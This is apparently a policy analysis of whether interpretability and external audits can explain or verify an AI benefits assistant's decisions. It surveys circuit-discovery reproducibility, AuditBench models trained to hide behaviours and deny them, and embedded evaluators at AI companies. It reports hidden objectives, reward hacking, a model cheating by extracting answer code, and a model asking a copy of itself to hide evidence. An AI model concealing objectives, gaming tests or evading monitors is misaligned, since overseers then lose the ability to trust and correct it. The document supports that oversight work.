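| Attribution graphs at Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku in detail; Claude Opus 4.6 in individual cases | Training the replacement; in 2025, hours of work per short prompt |
| Public software for attribution graphs | Open-weight models with up to 14 billion weights | The same, unless somebody has already trained a transcoder for the model |
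| Natural language autoencoders | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 | Training two copies of the model; hundreds of tokens written per activation |
| Editing the prompt | Any model the auditor can run | About $1 to $2 per investigation |

*Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is a free, public software library. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announces trained autoencoders for several open-weight models and reports that cost makes it impractical to describe every token of a long transcript. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of many tokens and describing the average. This helped when the relevant information was spread over a passage but hurt when it was concentrated in one place, as it might be if the model misread a single date.

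The integrator also fine-tuned its model, so a tool made for the supplier's original might no longer work on it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 12 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalisers made for the original models still named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. This is encouraging, but recognising a secret word in a description is much easier than recognising a misapplied rule.

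### A filing on the refused claim

If the supplier agreed to investigate and had a suitable replacement model, its researchers might report that the features active on the medical report's date matched the correct year and activated features for expired documents. They might also report that suppressing the expired-document features cut the probability of refusal from 70% to 25% (invented figures).

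This would be evidence that the assistant had read the date correctly, which neither the event log nor a ranking of inputs can provide. It would direct the integrator to the time limit. The integrator could also search past cases for the same pattern and find other people whose claims the assistant had wrongly recommended refusing. The auditor could test the time limit with less work by rewording the rule and running the claim again, but only after suspecting that the time limit was the problem, so internal evidence is most valuable when nobody has a good suspicion to test.

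The report would still cover only part of the decision. A graph explains one token, such as the word "refuse", but the assistant may have written hundreds of tokens before it. If an earlier sentence misstated the rule, the researchers would need another graph for that sentence. They would also have to state how much of the influence came from error nodes and which attention patterns they did not explain.

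It also would not explain how the model came to treat new claims like renewals. Descriptions of activations can suggest where to look for a cause. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, these descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. That led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers could confirm the cause only because they had the training data.

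In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose that buyers write "circuit-level traceability for high-stakes decisions" into their contracts. They also concede that the methods are labour-intensive and do not scale to the most advanced models, and they warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny. An agency that required a circuit-level account of every decision would probably get many that nobody had tested. It could more reasonably require the supplier to investigate selected disputes and report both failed and successful interventions.

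To do any of this, the supplier would need the exact model that was in service in March and everything in its context that day. If the supplier had deleted that version before the appeal, its researchers could only explain a different model.

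## Would two auditors reach the same explanation?

With today's methods for finding circuits, two competent auditors could study the same model with the same tool and reach contradictory explanations. A standard procedure would make them agree more often, but the explanation they agreed on could still be wrong.

### What auditors accept as evidence

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets professional rules for people who check an organisation's work on its own behalf. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the information they gather must be:

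- *relevant*: it bears on the purpose of the audit and falls within its scope;
- *reliable*: it is factual and current, and more so if the auditor obtained it directly or confirmed it elsewhere;
- *sufficient*: a "prudent, informed, and competent person" could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions.

Auditors of US government programmes follow the Government Accountability Office's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). Under its evidence requirements, evidence is reliable if measuring or testing again gives consistent results, and valid if it represents what it is offered to represent. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high gives reliable readings but not valid ones.

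Two auditors reading the same event log will both find that the assistant retrieved the rule on renewals at 10:42. They can also each change the date on the medical report and rerun the refused claim, provided the agency has kept the model and its settings, though they may need many runs to average out chance. An explanation of the model's internal computation is harder to reproduce, because an auditor has to make a series of technical choices to get one.

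### One task, 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much those choices matter in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers use this task more than any other to test methods for finding circuits.

GPT-2 small has 156 main components, with 32,491 connections, or edges, along which signals pass. The software estimates how much each edge contributes to the right answer and keeps the edges that matter most. An analyst has to choose:

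- the quantity the search uses to rank the edges;
- what to put in place of the signal on an edge that the analyst switches off, such as zero or an average;
- which altered prompts to take replacement signals from;
- the metric for judging the resulting circuit;
- the threshold the circuit has to reach on that metric, which determines its size;
- the wording of the prompts;
- the random seed, which in this study selected the prompts.

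Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend any of them. Mahale registered the options and the analysis plan before running the main experiment. One of the seven ranking quantities crashed the software every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the rest produced none that met the threshold.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a supplier might file under Annex IV of the EU AI Act. It placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers, and called the circuit sparse, moderate or distributed according to how many components it touched. All nine possible statements occurred:

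| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The flip rate is the chance that two combinations of settings, picked at random, lead to different statements. The chance that they lead to the same one is the sum of the squared shares, so

flip rate ≈ 1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + 0.087² + 0.065² + 0.063² + 0.037² + 0.036² + 0.012² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.73

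With nine statements, the rate could not exceed about 0.89 even if all of them were equally common.

The two most common statements contradict each other. For the same model and task, one places the behaviour in the early layers and the other places it in the late layers. The supplier and the agency's auditor could each choose defensible settings, make no mistakes, and still file these two contradictory statements.

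Mahale proposes a criterion for deciding whether such a claim is fit to file. At a tolerance of *α*, it is fit if

share of the commonest statement ≥ 1 − *α*

Even the study's loosest tolerance, 20%, required 80% of combinations to agree, and only 41.1% did. Mahale also wrote a simpler statement for people affected by a decision, who have a right to an explanation under Article 86. Its crudest version had two possible wordings, and the more common one still appeared in only 72.9% of combinations.

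### How much of the disagreement is about size?

The circuits themselves had little in common. Mahale measured their overlap as

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

and the median pair overlapped by 4%. Random circuits of typical size would overlap far less, by about 0.3%.

Differences in circuit size explain some of this. Of the 7,561 circuits, 2,492 had 10 edges and 2,067 had 10,000. Even if a 10-edge circuit lay wholly inside a 10,000-edge one, the two would overlap by only 0.1%, and pairs of these two sizes make up 18% of all pairs. Size also explains much of the contradiction about layers. The published counts imply that at least 2,067 of the 3,107 analyses that gave "early and distributed" had found circuits of 10,000 edges, while a "sparse" circuit is small by definition. Two analysts may therefore disagree because they are describing very different amounts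 of the model.

Mahale therefore repeated the calculation with various things held constant:

| What was held constant | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The replacement for a switched-off signal | 70.1% |
| The metric | 59.4% |
| Nothing, but the statement no longer mentions size | 57.3% |
| The circuit's size, and the statement no longer mentions it | 27.1% |

The metric mattered more than any other single setting, but three in five pairs still disagreed when it was standardised. The flip rate stayed above 20%, the limit Mahale set in advance, when size was both fixed and left out of the statement.

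The 27.1% figure probably makes the useful circuits look more consistent than they are. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement as others of their size, which pulls the average down. Among circuits with 10 to 2,000 edges, the flip rate within each size ranged from 34% to 58%, counting the size label as part of the statement.

The agreement among the largest circuits means little, because random selections of 1,000 edges or more also always produced the same statement. They touched every component in the model, so the program could not tell them apart. But the search did find something real, since with size held fixed, discovered circuits disagreed on 27.5% of pairs and random ones on 42.3%.

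These percentages may not hold for a commercial model. Mahale studied one small, old model on one task, and had not yet run a planned replication on a second small model when the study appeared in August. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit. One metric lost 0.3% of its combinations this way and another lost 78%, so a single metric supplied just over half of the surviving claims instead of the planned quarter.

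Mahale acknowledges that the program that wrote the statements is also open to dispute. Moving the boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed" made little difference, and the flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%. A harder problem is that a useful filing might not be about layers at all. Two analysts might disagree about the layers and still agree that the model looks for the name that appears twice and gives the other one. An agency would care much more about statements like this, which describe what the model does, but the study did not test them.

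### Could different circuits do the same job?

The disagreement between two circuits might be harmless if they carry out the same computation by different routes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this objection. Mahale tried to answer it by checking whether the circuits got the same sentences right.

On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of the sentences, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. Some of that agreement is luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa removes:

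kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The result was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing between two names, so they performed the task too poorly to be doing the same job. The largest were right about 95% of the time. Two unrelated circuits with that accuracy would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 90.5% of sentences by chance, so kappa mostly measures whether they make the same rare mistakes, and it could be near zero even if both complete the sentences very well.

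Makou and colleagues ran more direct tests on five models, using a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence, and must supply the next word. They extracted 75 circuits, using rare words for some and common words for others. The edges that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and vice versa, so the circuits were less specialised than they looked. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most word groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They could also swap internal signals between rare-word and common-word prompts without disturbing the computation.

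To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from memory. The tests detected the difference in six models where the two rules demonstrably used different components.

Makou and colleagues kept the analyst's settings the same and varied the words, so this doesn't refute Mahale. But Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) strengthen the objection in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which uses the same model and task as Mahale. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each completed every test sentence correctly without the rest of the model.

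Low overlap between two circuits is therefore poor evidence that they behave differently. Two auditors could each report a different one of these circuits and truthfully say that its edges are enough to produce the answer, but neither could claim to have found the way the model produces it, because the other circuit is also enough.

These experiments all concern connections or neurons. Anthropic built the attribution graphs for its larger models from features instead, and Makou and colleagues leave open whether feature circuits are any closer to unique.

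### Why there may be no single explanation

In a small enough network, researchers can check every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a simple function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly. Each could be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

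Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less capacity to spare. Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that the same is true of language models, even though they learn a vast number of tasks. Suppose five edges contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points towards the right answer, and the model needs 5 points to choose it. The edge worth 5 is enough alone, as are the edges worth 1 and 4 together and those worth 2 and 3, so there are three circuits with no edge in common. GPT-2 small has 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible sets of edges, so many of them will add up to nearly the same total. Chen and colleagues proved that several faithful circuits with little overlap must then exist, assuming that the contributions roughly add up and that the right answer wins by a clear margin.

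To show that a model follows a particular algorithm, researchers match the model's activations to the algorithm's steps, usually with simple linear formulas. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if they may use formulas of any complexity, then under reasonable assumptions they can match any neural network to any algorithm. An auditor using such formulas could find both the correct time limit and the wrong one in the same assistant. Allowing only linear formulas prevents this, but it assumes that the model stores information linearly.

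More recent models show the same ambiguity. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small open-weight models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Overwriting 12 chosen neurons with their values from the question about the hero usually changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 combinations of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two sets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

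Such alternatives turned up in 13 of 15 cases where the model was less sure of its answer, but in only 4 of 13 where it was confident. If that holds more widely, auditors would find competing explanations most often for borderline claims, which are the ones people tend to appeal. The evidence is thin because Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after looking at the results for one of the models.

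In another experiment, Yavuz got different results from two tests of the same neurons. Setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons' activity was nearly constant from question to question, so the model seems to rely on them to answer at all, whichever city the question is about. An auditor would need both tests to find this out. With only the first, they might report that the neurons hold the model's knowledge of Paris, and with only the second, that the neurons are irrelevant.

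### What a standard would have to fix

The obvious remedy is for auditors to agree on a procedure before they start. From these results, it would have to settle at least:

- the exact model, the prompts and the rewordings to test;
- the replacement signals, the metric and the size of the circuit;
- the rule for turning a circuit into a statement;
- the number of repeated searches, and what to do when they differ;
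- whether a test of the circuit keeps only the edges it lists.

Many researchers test a circuit while leaving all the outgoing edges of its components switched on, including edges that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A supplier could use this method to make an incomplete explanation look nearly perfect.

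Standardising the choices that change the circuits most could still leave auditors with different explanations. In Mahale's data, the choice of replacement signals, together with the prompts they came from, explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size. The metric explained 0.7% of it but had the largest effect on the statements.

A better search method reduces some of the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed one that gave equally or more consistent circuits when they drew a new sample of similar prompts. But the circuits still varied with the wording of the prompts. When the researchers gave GPT-2 small 1,000 sentences that tested whether it matched verbs to their subjects, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence structure, with almost no overlap between the groups. The model seems to use different circuits for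 different wordings. For the disability assistant, this could mean that an auditor who finds a circuit using doctors' letters in full sentences learns little about how the assistant handles letters in note form, and a standard that prescribed one wording would hide this problem.

When repeated searches find different circuits, Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the edges that most searches find. This is sensible, and results from Chen and colleagues partly support it. In 20 searches that discouraged overlap, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone were enough to complete more than 90% of the sentences correctly. Chen and colleagues reduced these to a core of three edges that still got 86.7% right. However, when they split the task by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three, so the model may not need an edge even if every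 search finds it.

Lan and colleagues think it is too early for a fixed rulebook. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, until a third paper showed that both were partly right but had used methods that made them impossible to compare. In June 2026 they proposed:

- a public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of published findings, which at present often disappear into chat servers and private messages;
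- guidelines that experts draw from those discussions and keep revising;
- a system that records which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each finding depends on.

Biologists have a similar standard, MIAME, which sets out the minimum researchers must report about certain gene experiments so that others can interpret and repeat them. The proposal would help an auditor judge a supplier's filing, but only after researchers have spent years on work that brings them little credit. Lan and colleagues themselves say that nobody should rely on such a system until people have tested it in practice, and that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

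Mahale's criterion could be used sooner. The supplier would list the settings a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report what share of the settings led to the statement it filed. A regulator would not have to decide which settings are correct.

That makes the criterion practical, but it also means that a claim can pass without being true. Suppose a standard required circuits of 10,000 edges. All 2,067 such circuits in the study led to the same statement, so the claim would pass at any tolerance, even though circuits of that size give almost no information about which parts of the model matter. A supplier could also list only a few similar settings, or file a statement so vague that every circuit fits it. An independent body should therefore draw up the list of settings and the form of the statement. In GAO's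 terms, a fixed procedure can make the evidence reliable, but somebody still has to show that the evidence is valid.

To do that, Méloux and colleagues suggest judging explanations by whether they help people predict and control what a model does. Suppose one auditor's circuit points to the expiry date on the medical report and another's to the time limit for renewals. The agency could pick fifty other claims and, before anyone runs the assistant on them, have each auditor write down which recommendations will change if the agency updates the reports and which will change if it rewords the time limit. If only one auditor predicts the changes correctly, the agency knows which explanation to act on. If both do equally well, it may not matter to the agency that they named different edges.

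## What can auditors learn from a model's internals that documents do not show?

An auditor who can examine a model's internals may find a tendency that the supplier's documents don't mention, even one that contradicts the model's answers about itself. But in a large 2026 comparison of auditing tools, clever ways of questioning a model worked better than examining its internals. Only a few outside assessors have deep access to the leading commercial models, all under private agreements, and ordinary government buyers have far less.

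It is easier to use interpretability to check a supplier's claim than to explain a decision. Suppose the supplier's system card states that the model does not favour employers over workers. An auditor who found a sign of favouritism in the activations could run pairs of claims through the assistant to test whether the tendency is real. The auditor wouldn't need to find the one circuit behind the warehouse worker's refusal, about which another auditor might disagree. The tendency would be missing from the documents if the supplier never noticed it, for instance because the model picked it up from data that looked harmless.

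### The 2025 auditing game

In the best-known demonstration, a game run in 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. Four teams that didn't know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data.

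This is good evidence that extra access helps, but weaker evidence that interpretability does. A team that can search the training data might find the objective there without examining the model's activations. Comparing teams that differ in both tools and data can't separate the effects of the two.

The same study introduced user persona sampling, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. But such methods don't always work. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

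### AuditBench

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They trained 14 behaviours into versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. These included flattering the user, inventing citations, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained in each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, one tougher than the other, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

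The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the target, change the target's standing instructions and, in most versions of the test, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
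| Text completion: the target continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the auditor writes the opening words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools produced these results only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools worked no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it.

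How much the five internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the milder method against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations and the same method. With the tougher method, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Altering a model's activations often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent then pursued false leads.

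Internal tools helped the agent solve some cases that it missed with ordinary chat. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of governments. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with either text completion or prefilling, which used extra prompts. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No internal tool helped the agent find this, while user persona sampling exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on the other.

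Evidence is also of little use to an investigator who can't interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human auditor or a stronger model might have followed the clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to get better at using such evidence.

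A buyer should also be careful with these figures because researchers had planted every behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that emerges gradually in ordinary training. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because all 56 models had one. A later test by Karvonen and colleagues, on mistakes that nobody had planted, found no benefit from similar internal tools.

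The best questioning methods also require more access than an ordinary customer gets. For text completion and user persona sampling, the auditor must control the exact text that enters the model, including the markers that separate speakers, which commercial chat services normally add themselves. A supplier could give an auditor this control without revealing any weights.

### Can behavioural tests rule out a hidden objective?

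Seth and Sankarapu, two of the three researchers who proposed writing circuit-level traceability into contracts, argued in May 2026 that laws and standards now call for proof that testing can't provide, such as proof that a model has no hidden objective or won't deceive its users. A test records only what a model does during the test, so a model that conceals an objective whenever it is being examined will produce the same results as a model with no hidden objective.

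Probability theory gives a way to see how far this goes. Before any test, the auditor has some odds in mind that the model hides an objective. After a test finds nothing,

new odds = old odds × P(finds nothing | hidden objective) / P(finds nothing | no hidden objective)

If a model conceals a hidden objective perfectly, an audit is as likely to find nothing as it would be if the model had no hidden objective, so the odds don't move however many tests the auditor runs. Real models conceal imperfectly, so finding nothing does lower the odds. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% probability that the model has a hidden objective and never accuses a model without one. If the audit would catch a hidden objective 35.5% of the time, as ordinary chat did in AuditBench, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 6.7%. With the best tool's 58% success rate, it falls to about 4.5%. On the hardest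 group of models in AuditBench, where the success rate averaged 22.2%, it would fall only to 8%.

Behavioural tests provide evidence, but far too little to certify that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence. AuditBench partly meets that condition because its best tools needed no internal evidence, but a 58% success rate with ten guesses is not routine detection.

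The same formula applies to internal tools. Seth and Sankarapu cite linear probes, simple detectors trained on activations, that caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 10 of an agency's 10,000 recommendations were deceptive, such a probe would flag all or nearly all of the 10 along with about 100 honest ones, so roughly one in eleven flagged recommendations would be deceptive. Probes are also trained on examples of deception that researchers already have, so they might miss unfamiliar kinds.

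Seth and Sankarapu accept much of this. They call internal evidence necessary for claims of absence, but say that interpretability is too immature to settle such claims alone. Their proposal is a voluntary pilot in which the supplier makes a narrow claim that a verifier can check, for example that the model reliably ignores instructions hidden in letters. Besides the usual test results, the supplier would provide:

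- a probe that detects from the activations when a prompt contains such instructions, with a score of at least 0.95 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection 1;
- an experiment in which disabling certain components makes the behaviour fail, by a margin set in advance;
- a comparison showing that the probe's signal or the components' role emerged during safety training and was not there before.

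An independent verifier would repeat all three inside secure hardware that keeps the weights sealed, within a fixed computing budget, and publish the outcome even if the results didn't hold up. This is more demanding than any requirement in GSA's drafts. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a supplier could still train its model to produce a tidy signal for the probe while something else controlled the behaviour. They hope that faking three kinds of evidence would be harder than faking one. By their estimate, probes and smaller experiments are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but the full set is not feasible for models with more than 405 billion.

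Comparing the model before and after training may be the most useful part for a buyer. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than by questioning the model. If the integrator said it had trained the assistant only on past benefit decisions, an auditor with both sets of weights could check whether the changes were consistent with that claim.

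The agency doesn't need any of this for most of what it wants to know. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient to set bounds on bias and to show that a model has some ability. The agency can measure how often the assistant misapplies the renewal rule by giving it claims with known answers. Seth and Sankarapu's account of what governments demand is less solid than their point about concealment, because they checked only four of the 21 laws and policies in their survey against the primary texts.

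### What assessors found in traces and incident records

Recent safety assessments have relied heavily on companies' internal information, which does not always include data from inside the model. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, including a version without its usual safeguards, and to its unsummarised reasoning traces. It also answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents during internal use. The access listed did not include the model's weights or activations.

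METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Depending on how METR treated the cheating, the estimate was very different:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
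|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. A system card that gave just one of them would have left out the cheating and the choice behind the number. METR gave more weight to other benchmark scores from OpenAI and to the long-term trend when judging whether the model was dangerously capable.

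In one recorded incident, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This somewhat reassured METR, which reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught such things, it would probably also catch worse ones. But METR would worry more if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR concluded that a test before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from an evasive one, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

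Anthropic has used activations more directly, but mainly to find leads. In the case of Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers, the training data settled the matter.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. An assessor inside the company could find that out, but neither a list of activations nor a system card would show it.

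### METR at Anthropic

Companies have given outsiders access gradually. The contract terms that OpenAI published in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing their work, and treated even the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were similar. METR said that OpenAI had not made it change any conclusions but could legally have blocked those based on non-public information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

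In a pilot early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning traces, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Outside evaluators are meant to see that material and report what they conclude from it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require some redactions but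 can't veto the team's conclusions.

Unlike the earlier terms, these include no veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the earlier terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication entirely, though it redacted nothing.

Redaction can still remove most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR states that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and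 could not discuss.

Readers therefore know what is missing, which is better than leaving the gaps undisclosed. But outsiders can't repeat the work from the published version, so it would not count as sufficient evidence for an internal auditor. An agency that used it would be relying on METR's judgment.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have employee-like access there too. The agreements that the company announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

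| Assessor | Task | Access or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training checkpoints and training data; some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and monitoring records for that run |
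| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | Six weeks; a handful of models with raw traces; selected internal tests |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Analysis of model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Of the four tasks, only Goodfire's centres on interpretability, and the main readers of its findings are inside OpenAI. Goodfire will publish some of them, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work may make OpenAI's models safer without giving buyers an independent check.

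Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment for the pilot, and its staff need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI declined. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

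Apollo has similar rights to explain its limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

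Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, criticised these limits in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees can tell an assessor what to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

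The companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, since an assessor with this much access could learn how to build a competing model. But that worry also gives them grounds to withhold the most informative material. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

### What an ordinary buyer can obtain

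The benefits agency and its integrator are much further from the model than any of these assessors:

| Material | Who can use it | What it could add for the refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The agency, the integrator and their auditor | Whether a newer medical report changes the recommendation |
| Raw reasoning traces | METR and Transluce, by agreement; anyone running an open-weight reasoning model | Doubts that a summary left out |
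| Weights and activations | The supplier; anyone, if the model is open-weight | Whether the assistant read the date correctly |
| Pretraining data and checkpoints | The supplier; at OpenAI, Apollo and METR in part | When a tendency to refuse first appeared |
| Supplier's staff and internal records | METR at Anthropic; Apollo at OpenAI, with restrictions | Whether anyone had seen the same mistake before |

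Even GSA's March draft would not have let an agency inspect weights, question the supplier's engineers or read the supplier's incident records. An integrator that buys access under standard terms has no greater right to do these things. If its product runs on an open-weight model, the integrator can give the auditor the weights, though usually not the pretraining data.

The agency can read the assessors' published reports for free, and they may help it choose a supplier. But those reports concern general dangers, such as whether a model sabotages its developers' controls, and often cover versions still in training. The agency's assistant is a released model that the integrator has since fine-tuned, so a favourable report on the original would not show that the assistant applies the time limit for renewals correctly. If the report is redacted, it might not even show why the assessor was satisfied.

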